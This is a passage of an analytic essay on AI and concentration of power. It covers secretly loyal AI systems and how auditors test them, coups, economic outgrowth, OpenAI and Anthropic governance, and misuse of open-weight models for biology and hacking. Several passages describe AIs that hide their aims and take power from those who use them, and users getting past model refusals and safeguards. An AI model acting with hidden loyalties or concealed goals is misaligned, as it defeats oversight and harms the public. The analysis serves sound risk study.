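Defenders also have some advantages. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of people whom a secretly loyal system would most plausibly serve at about 25, mostly senior officials and AI executives, so auditors could test for loyalty to each of them. This is less reassuring for auditors who can only ask questions, at least, because Lamerton and Roger found a low success rate even when the auditor knew whom to test for. A government could also have models from several companies check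 one another, since the same conspirator is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. But that works only while the companies' models are similarly capable. According to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, in which case no other model would be good enough to check its models.

### Access for a few people

The first two risks require governments or armies to adopt AI widely. Exclusive access can be dangerous without that, but only if one or very few projects are well ahead and a few people inside such a project control what the best systems do.

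A feedback loop in AI research could produce such a lead, as the previous section discussed. Davidson and colleagues add two other possible causes, rising costs and a government merging the companies' projects. Within a project, access could narrow for legitimate reasons. A company may decide that a system able to design weapons is too dangerous to give to its customers, and later to most of its staff. Once AI does the research, the staff no longer need access for their jobs. A chief executive could still demand it, and so could a head of state who cited national security. They and the senior officials who oversee the project are best placed to exploit exclusive access.

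Someone with superhuman hacking abilities could take over military robots that others had built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such a cyberattack is especially attractive because it both disables a country's forces and gives the attacker control of them. It would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the robots, since they might then share the same flaws. A company with a large industrial base could instead build its own weapons quickly, using AI and robots in place of engineers and factory workers who might report what they saw. Davidson and colleagues consider it riskier and less plausible for a company to build weapons in secret than to become an industrial giant first and convert its factories to weapons production when the government intervenes.

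The three risks can reinforce one another. In another of their scenarios, the US government puts all frontier development under one director, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he begins to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology, he has these systems make every later system secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has good enough AI to detect this. The army buys the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

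A state that won a race for the most powerful AI could be vulnerable to a takeover by whoever happens to control the system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls such takeovers "snap coups". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues more generally that courts, legislatures and rival companies can check an actor only while it cannot vastly out-think and out-execute them. The checks might survive if comparable AI spread to those institutions in time.

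### Growing richer than everyone else

A company or country might also gain control without using force or breaking any laws, by becoming so rich that nobody could effectively oppose it.

Suppose an actor produces 1% of the world's output and doubles its production every year, while everyone else's grows by 3% a year. After *t* years, the actor produces 0.01 × 2^*t* and the others produce 0.99 × 1.03^*t*, measured in units of the world's output at the start. The two amounts are equal when (2/1.03)^*t* = 99, which takes 6.9 years. The actor passes 90% of the total about three years later. The result depends heavily on whether the rest of the world stays slow:

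| Annual growth in the rest of the world | Years until the actor has half of output | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 9 | 13 |
| 50% | 16 | 24 |
| 80% | 44 | 64 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

A starting share of 1% of the world economy is also high for a company. By 80,000 Hours' figures, Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion in a world economy of $110 trillion. That is about 0.6%, and revenue overstates what a retailer produces because it includes the cost of the goods it buys to resell.

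Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how one country's economic lead could grow. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can invest its output in more workers, which produce more output, so its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. In the essay's simple model, output is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and the gap keeps widening. The formula gives infinite output after a finite time, so it can only describe a period before physical limits set in.

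Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with one another and had the same technology, they would outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could get there if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold.

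Copying is a bigger obstacle. An American company with superhuman AI would earn far more by selling its services to German factories than by leaving those factories idle, but the sales would put new machines in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, making Americans poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would slow down by itself, because a company staffed by AI has no employees to bribe or recruit as spies. That argument applies more to leaks than to sales.

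A company would find it harder than a country to overtake the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, the company begins with $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before rivals catch up with its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital. To overtake it, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI matches humans at all work, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. The essay's author later judged the company's chances to be better, because it might by then have gone through an intelligence explosion and have much better AI. But the company would also need the government not to intervene throughout this period.

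Even a partial economic lead could weaken democracy. Governments now have a financial reason to keep people healthy and educated, since workers pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would fade, as it often does in countries that rely on oil revenue. Elections might continue, but officials would have more to fear from losing a few companies than from angering millions of voters. This seems more likely than one company owning most of the world, because it requires neither a monopoly nor extraordinary growth. However, the companies might share the influence, so democracy could weaken without any one project being in charge.

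### Controlling what people can know

80,000 Hours calls the second non-violent route *epistemic interference*, meaning anything that makes it harder for people to understand that they are losing power and organise against it. A company could do this deliberately by hiding how capable its systems were, or by using AI to lobby every member of a legislature individually with arguments, money and help for the next campaign. It could also happen without anyone planning it. If AI changed the economy every few weeks, only people with the best systems might be able to keep up.

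People who rely on an AI adviser to explain a proposed merger may get an answer that favours the company that built the adviser, either because someone trained it to do so or because nobody checked. Dependence on an AI adviser could also decide a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army whose officers nearly all consult the same AI system. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups have often worked because potential opponents believed such claims.

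80,000 Hours considers this the least studied of the routes and doubts that it alone would produce extreme concentration of power. It is also unclear how much better AI could become at manipulating people. The more immediate danger is probably delay, since a project with only a few months' lead would gain a good deal if everyone else spent those months arguing about whether the lead was real.

### Why a lead might still not be enough

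A coup in one country would leave other countries with their own armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. Davidson and colleagues argue that if the country led the world in AI, its new rulers could use that lead to hold back other countries' AI, develop decisive weapons or grow faster than everyone else. This is possible, but it would be a second difficult step after the coup itself. The rulers would have to keep the lead through the disruption of the coup, while foreign governments would have strong reasons to stop trading with them.

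*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not establish permanent disempowerment unless one can explain why the available means of correction would fail. Part of the explanation is that a dictator with an AI workforce could dismiss even the allies who had helped with the coup, and that AI systems could keep pursuing the dictator's aims after the dictator's death. This explanation is much stronger for a world government than for a national one, because outside powers could still intervene against a regime that controlled only one state.

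Voters, courts, journalists, generals and rival companies would also resist a takeover, since they would lose power, and most could act early if they saw it coming. A company's data centres are in known places, and a government can cut off their electricity. The company's best hope would be to act before its opponents could stop it. Competition lawsuits often take years, and a company that ran much of the economy could warn that breaking it up would cause a crash. Resistance would be a much weaker obstacle to a head of state, who already commands the police and can delay investigations from the inside.

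The AI systems might also turn on whoever used them. Anyone who suspected that their systems were *misaligned*, meaning that the systems did not reliably pursue the goals their developers intended, would be foolish to use them in a coup, and armies might refuse to buy them. But misalignment deters people only if they can see signs of it. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader might unknowingly use systems that were hiding their aims, succeed for a while, and then lose power to the systems. That possibility makes lasting rule by the leader less likely, but a takeover by the systems would not return power to the people who had lost it.

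## Are well-intentioned universities, companies and states safe holders of such a lead?

A large lead would be less dangerous if the people holding it meant well and somebody could stop them when they went wrong. The likely holders, according to the claim, are universities, companies and states, which differ in what they can build, what they are for, and who can overrule their leaders.

| Developer | Resources | Declared aim | Who can check its leaders |
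|---|---|---|---|
| University | Skilled researchers, but too little computing power for frontier training | Knowledge, usually published | Governing board, funders, other academics, courts |
| Company | Chips, staff, and money from investors and customers | Profit, sometimes combined with a public mission | Board, shareholders, courts, regulators, employees who can leave |
| State | Taxes, an army, and legal power over companies on its territory | The security and welfare of its citizens | Voters, courts and a legislature in a democracy; in a dictatorship, mostly other states |

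### Do universities still belong in the claim?

Even well-intentioned universities, companies and states are hardly safe holders of such a lead. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and companies and universities jointly produced five. Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, each produced 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, while OpenAI produced 19 in 2025 alone.

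Epoch AI, which compiles the data, counts some models as notable for their historical importance or because many researchers cite them, even if they are not frontier models. A fairly weak model from a university can qualify, so the figure of one in 95 probably overstates how much frontier work universities do. Companies also carry out the largest training runs, and Stanford HAI attributes the growth in the world's AI computing power mainly to the big cloud companies' new data centres and to demand for frontier models.

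Universities were still competitive about ten years ago. In a June 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained to fellow founder Elon Musk why that was ending. A big cluster of machines used to let a company run more experiments at once, but it could not run one large experiment quickly, so Google's extra machines gave it little advantage over an academic laboratory. Then researchers learned to combine hundreds of chips on a single experiment, so an experiment could be a hundred times larger and take about the same time. Sutskever thought the smallest competitive cluster had grown between tenfold and a hundredfold.

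A university might still discover the idea that starts an intelligence explosion, but if it published the idea, companies could apply it at once on far more machines. If a government built a frontier data centre on a campus, the lead would belong to whoever controlled the machines, probably the government. Universities are therefore relevant as a source of ideas and researchers, but only companies and states could realistically hold a decisive lead.

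### A company founded to avoid an "AGI dictatorship"

A company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the board, so directors have a reason to care about profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to make their directors answer to others besides shareholders. OpenAI put a nonprofit in control of its business, and Anthropic gave a trust the right to choose most of the company's directors.

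OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Sam Altman, a co-founder, proposed that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. By the summer of 2017, the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed with Elon Musk, one of their main funders, to create a for-profit company. They then had to decide who would control it.

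Their emails are unusually direct evidence of what well-meaning developers think about power, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish. It released them in December 2024, while Musk was suing the company, and blacked out some passages. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, an Associated Press report, quotes the most important email and describes the publication as OpenAI's attempt to show its side of the story.

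By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In his own, less stark proposal that September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to about 12 members, or 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world, and his influence would fall to a quarter of the votes. But all except one of the existing directors would have to approve each new one. Any two directors could therefore have blocked an appointment, so Musk, who wanted the right to appoint four, could have prevented the dilution he was promising.

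On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a third co-founder, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They warned Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control. They did not accuse him of lying, but they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary" once the company made real progress. As evidence, they noted that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

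Musk had argued that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. They also reminded him that he shared their worry that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that it made no sense to respond with a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

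They also did not understand why Altman wanted to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the nonprofit. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

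The founders' email helped keep Musk from controlling OpenAI, but not from controlling another AI project. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX, and SpaceX's recent stock-market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

### Did OpenAI's safeguards hold?

In 2019 OpenAI created a company with a cap on investors' profits, placed it under the nonprofit, and made Altman chief executive. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed him. Days later he returned, and a new board replaced the one that had dismissed him. A board may therefore have the legal right to remove a leader but be unable to make the removal last.

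OpenAI restructured again in 2025, and its business became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). The foundation has no shareholders, but its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a decision that slowed the company could cost the foundation a lot of money.

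A federal court heard this history in Musk's lawsuit, in which Stuart Russell testified about the advantage of reaching AGI first. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He asked the court to remove Altman, undo the 2025 restructuring and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. SFist reports a range of $79 billion to $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

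Much of the testimony concerned character. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk's lawyers pressed Altman on a statement by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman replied that he had not seen her testimony. When they asked whether he was honest, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes.

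No court has ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its founding mission, because the court found that Musk had sued too late. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, all nine jurors found that he had missed the time limits of three years for his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years for his claim that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, explains that jurors were to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form once they had found the claims late, so they never had to decide whether to believe Musk.

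Musk said he would appeal, but by August he had not formally done so, because other claims were still open and he was waiting for the court to enter a separate judgment on the dismissed ones. In the open claims, Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by making exclusive deals on technology and computing power and by restricting what OpenAI's investors could fund. The judge doubted these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she let them proceed and appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute.

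The verdict is poor evidence about anyone's intentions, but it is better evidence about how well courts can check a frontier project. The lawsuit began in 2024 and took two years to produce a decision that left the main question unanswered, while the leads that could matter in an intelligence explosion may last only months.

### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have presented their company as the more careful developer. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, it had to explain to investors who would be in charge.

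Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes control split between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) estimates that the seven together own only about 10% of the company.

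NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would need directors willing to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission against outside investors, and perhaps against a single founder, but would offer much less protection if the founders and staff agreed on something dangerous.

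Dividing power among seven founders is still safer than giving it to one person. A chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's systems would have to persuade or deceive at least three colleagues to keep the founders' vote on his side. But the seven have worked together for years, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock-exchange rules would usually require that committee to be independent, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic.

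The same arrangements can make a company safer and its leaders harder to remove. If investors pushed Anthropic to release a profitable but dangerous model, as they might, the founders' votes would help it resist. Those votes would also help the founders resist investors who thought the founders themselves had become dangerous. Neither the trust nor the special share gives users or the public a vote, though the company's decisions would affect them.

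### What can a state do to a company?

A state can gain control of a frontier model without training one. It writes the law under which a company exists, and it can investigate, fine, tax or break up the company, or imprison its executives. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers. In July 2017, Brockman set out a path for OpenAI that began with a nonprofit, continued with a for-profit company from 2018, and ended with a "Government project (when: ??)".

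The powers that officials have used on OpenAI so far are more ordinary. The company negotiated its 2025 restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and obtained a commitment that the nonprofit would stay in control. In 2026 Musk asked a federal court to undo the restructuring. Engadget reports that the judge was very reluctant to reverse the work of public officials, and that she had earlier called his request to halt the conversion "extraordinary and rarely granted". A state may therefore have the legal power to change who runs a frontier company long before its officials or judges are willing to use it.

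This restraint is useful when the state is the danger. A president who could replace the head of an AI company at will could put a loyal supporter in charge of its systems. The checks on a democratic government (elections, courts, a legislature) are much stronger than those on a company's founders, but the government also has much more power to misuse. If it took over a leading project, it would hold the AI lead as well as control the army and police, and the country would lose an independent company that could refuse an unlawful order.

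A government may also mean well only toward its own citizens. People in other countries can't punish a president who mistreats them the way voters can. Americans may consider a lead safe because American institutions would control it, while Nigerians or Indonesians may consider it no safer than a lead held by a company.

### Why might good intentions fail?

Good intentions may not make the holder of such a lead safe, partly because a decent person may have a stronger motive to seize power than a selfish one. Davidson and colleagues, in their report on AI-enabled coups, note that someone seeking power might sincerely believe that failing to act would be catastrophic. Suppose a project's leader thinks that a rival's victory would carry a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the leader's own victory only 5%. With eight billion people alive, that difference amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths.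 To a leader who believes this, a court order or a lost election looks like a technicality. Such a leader might also keep going when the personal risk was high enough to make a selfish plotter give up.

The rival may also believe that it is the safer holder of the lead. Both leaders could be sincere, but they cannot both be right, and each has a reason to trust their own side too much. OpenAI's founders nearly made this mistake in 2017, when they feared what Hassabis might do with AGI but almost gave Musk control of their own project. Sutskever and Brockman explained that they had been careless about what that control would mean for the world because success had seemed too hubristic to think about.

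Intentions also change, and a decisive lead would remove much of what keeps them steady. Most people behave well partly because they need others, who can criticise them, refuse to help or leave. A leader with a loyal AI workforce would need hardly anyone, so their good behaviour before the lead would be weak evidence of how they would behave with it. The lead would also attract ambitious people, and flatterers would still have strong reasons to stay close to the leader.

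Even if a leader's character never changed, someone else would eventually take over. Presidents lose elections, and chief executives retire, die or lose the confidence of their boards. Anthropic has planned for this in unusual detail. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has disappeared, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard, which makes a sudden takeover of the board harder. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. But those provisions depend on people willing to enforce them, and a project with a decisive lead might have little to fear from enforcement.

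The remaining objection applies even to a ruler who stays kind forever. People disagree about religion, about how much freedom to trade for safety, and about what they owe to animals and future generations. A ruler who could settle such questions for everybody would impose one set of answers, and nobody could correct the mistakes. Everyone else would live as they do only with the ruler's permission, somewhat like a slave with a gentle master. They would lack what the political philosopher Philip Pettit calls non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that power is used.

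Some of these objections are better supported than others. Succession is almost certain if the position lasts long enough. How often and how quickly power corrupts people is an empirical question, and individuals vary a great deal. The objection about domination is moral, and someone could accept it fully and still prefer the kind ruler if they thought the realistic alternatives were a cruel dictatorship or human extinction.

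### The case for a well-meaning leader

Motives affect what people do. Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their shares and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, so that they could work with Musk. They then risked losing him and his money by telling him his plan was dangerous. People who cared only about money would probably have accepted it.

A careful leader could also use a lead to slow down. A project six months ahead can spend four months testing its systems and still be in front, whereas a project three weeks ahead would lose first place by doing so. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. A leader who believes this is worth having, provided the lead is long enough for the project to act on that belief.

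So far there is little sign of anyone using a lead to slow down. Anthropic has warned investors in a filing that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as meaning that, apart from inviting in outside evaluators, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. This is a weak test of good intentions, because frontier companies' leads have recently been only weeks long, but it suggests that a company's caution depends on its competitors as well as its values.

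Refusing power may also leave it to somebody worse. If either a project run by reluctant people or one run by reckless people is bound to get a decisive lead, the reluctant people should probably try to win. But it is hard to know whether the choice is that narrow. People worried about who would control AI have added to the number of projects competing to build it. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a rival.

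A leader who really is reluctant can make this argument much more convincing by accepting limits in advance. Musk's promise to let his control shrink was weak because he could have stopped it from shrinking. An honest leader gives up very little by making a promise that other people can enforce, so refusing to make one is some evidence of how the leader would act later.

### What evidence could decide between them?

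The most useful evidence would come from cases where a safeguard had to work against the leaders' wishes. If Anthropic's trust replaced a director over the founders' objections, or its directors stopped a very profitable release and the decision held, that would count in favour of corporate checks. OpenAI's board in 2023 is an example of a check that failed. Outsiders could learn a lot from a few more cases, especially if they could see the reasons for each decision.

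Founder-controlled companies offer some evidence about what people do when shareholders cannot remove them. The Straits Times mentions Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety after resisting shareholder activists on the subject for years. One example proves little, since companies with ordinary boards also ignore warnings. A fair test would compare many founder-controlled companies with similar companies whose shareholders can replace the chief executive, and check which gave up profits sooner to prevent harm.

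For about three centuries the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and they generally gave the power back. These dictators governed alongside a senate, other magistrates and an army of citizens. Julius Caesar became dictator for life after his legions had defeated his opponents. This suggests that the people around the earlier dictators did much to restrain them, although Caesar may simply have been more ambitious. To separate the two explanations, historians would need to count how many rulers with no effective opposition gave up power voluntarily and how many kept it. Even if many gave it up, the holder of a decisive lead in AI might behave differently, because those rulers needed human soldiers and officials and the holder might not.

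## What could a small malicious group do with AI, and could it seize power?

A small group can't train a frontier model, because it doesn't have a data centre or billions to spend. It has to use AI that somebody else trained, so it starts behind the companies and states that could gain a decisive lead. How far behind it starts depends on how it gets its model.

### Getting hold of a capable model

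The easiest way for a malicious group to misuse AI is to open an account with a commercial service and lie about the purpose. These services refuse many dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users, but neither safeguard is reliable. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much large language models help beginners with computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude models for risky work on viruses or toxins. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a Guardian report, describes five such cases and says some of the users got around Claude's refusals. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments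 to prepare for pandemics, so such a request doesn't prove bad intent.

Limiting a model to selected customers doesn't always keep others out either. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to only about 40 companies. A handful of people from a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly didn't use it for hacking, but Fortune (2026) noted that they still had access when the story came out. Anthropic could still shut them out because they had no copy of the model.

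A group can avoid the operator altogether by downloading an open-weight model. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tested several and found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap (*Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, 2026). Once a group has downloaded a model, nobody can monitor it and the developer can't withdraw it.

A small group that stole a frontier model would match the leading project in software, but small groups are badly equipped for such a theft. A leak is more plausible. Meta's Llama model, for example, appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). Either way, the group would need enough hardware to run the model.

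### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both measured the lag by finding how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. Epoch has tracked general capability and, more recently, hacking, and lists its results in *Open-weight models*. AISI measured only hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

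| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Average or range of lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available up to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

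The lag between open-weight and closed models in hacking may have shrunk and then grown again, but the tests differ too much to be sure. AISI warned in July that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump closed models had made in April.

Even a four-month lag behind the leading AI project is a serious handicap for a group that wants to seize power. If capability doubles every four months, the group's opponents have systems twice as capable. If an intelligence explosion made capability double every half month, the same lag would leave the group behind by a factor of 256. The leading project can also run hundreds of thousands of copies of its model, while the group can afford far fewer, so the group would still be weaker even if it stole that model intact.

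The lag behind the frontier delays a group that only wants to destroy, but doesn't stop it. AISI describes this delay as preparation time for defenders. Epoch has also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, so eventually the group won't need to rent a server.

### Biology: what has anyone tested?

The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with the safety filters turned off.

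In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants (four people) finished the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the group without it. That difference is too small to be meaningful. The group with AI did get further through most of the procedures, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean AI made success less likely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

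The trial was better at ruling out a huge effect than at detecting a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from AI. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

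The models have improved since then, and their earlier mistakes seem to have affected the results. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task required participants to choose a design on a computer before starting practical work. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them, or 21%, had then succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a design that could work, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Those 29 were perhaps the more able participants, which would inflate the figure. But many of the failures began with bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

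AI already helps a great deal with purely digital work. In the study of biology tasks on a computer, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than when a beginner used them, so a group may soon need less skill to get good answers.

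The physical work remains, and biologists disagree about how much protection it gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. RAND puts more weight on the number of steps, because an attacker also has to get materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and can fail at each step. Earlier tests of planning are consistent with either view. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI study of 100 people and a RAND exercise. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI, but both used models that are now very old.

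Users who are already trained may be more worrying. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London quoted by Digi24, says that AI amplifies existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. If so, the danger grows fastest among states and well-equipped laboratories, followed by small groups that recruit a few good scientists.

### Cyberattacks

Hacking suits small groups better, because the whole attack can happen on computers. AISI tests models on a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert around 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed unusually large jumps in performance in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks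 from start to finish. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

The length of task that models can complete is also growing quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that it had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, an open-weight model four to seven months behind the best closed model could handle tasks between a third and a half as long.

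These attacks are cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so a group with $100,000 could make more than 2,000 attempts. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. So although defenders may have months before an open-weight model catches up with the frontier, they may have only days between publishing a fix and facing an attack on everybody who hasn't installed it. Safeguards didn't help much in these tests. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, assisted with offensive hacking without refusing, although it was well behind the leading American models.

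The best-known real case has limited relevance to small groups. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work. But Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Even if only a few people carried it out, they had a state behind them to choose targets, pay for the work and protect them from arrest. They were also spying, which is very different from causing mass death.

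Still, humans had to do little of the campaign's routine work. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Anthropic detected the campaign. A small group can now download a comparable model and run it where no company will notice. 80,000 Hours thinks that even the worst cyberattacks wouldn't come close to causing extinction by themselves, though they might give someone access to more dangerous weapons.

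### Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists

Few private groups have tried as hard to kill on a large scale as Aum Shinrikyo. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and members with science degrees. It spent years trying to use botulinum toxin and anthrax but caused no known deaths with them, partly because its anthrax strain was harmless. It then turned to sarin, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, and attacked the Tokyo subway the next year.

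The cult also wanted to govern. It ran 25 candidates for the Japanese parliament in 1990, and all lost. It later organised itself into ministries, like a government. Police raided its buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested its leader within two months. The killings made it easier for the state to destroy the cult and gave nobody a reason to obey it.

The Aum case is only partly reassuring about how much damage a small group could do with AI. A modern AI adviser might have caught some of the cult's scientific mistakes, though it probably wouldn't have fixed the haste and secrecy that made them more likely. The case is more reassuring about whether such a group could seize power, because better science wouldn't have won the cult any votes or soldiers.

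### Destroying takes one success, and ruling takes thousands

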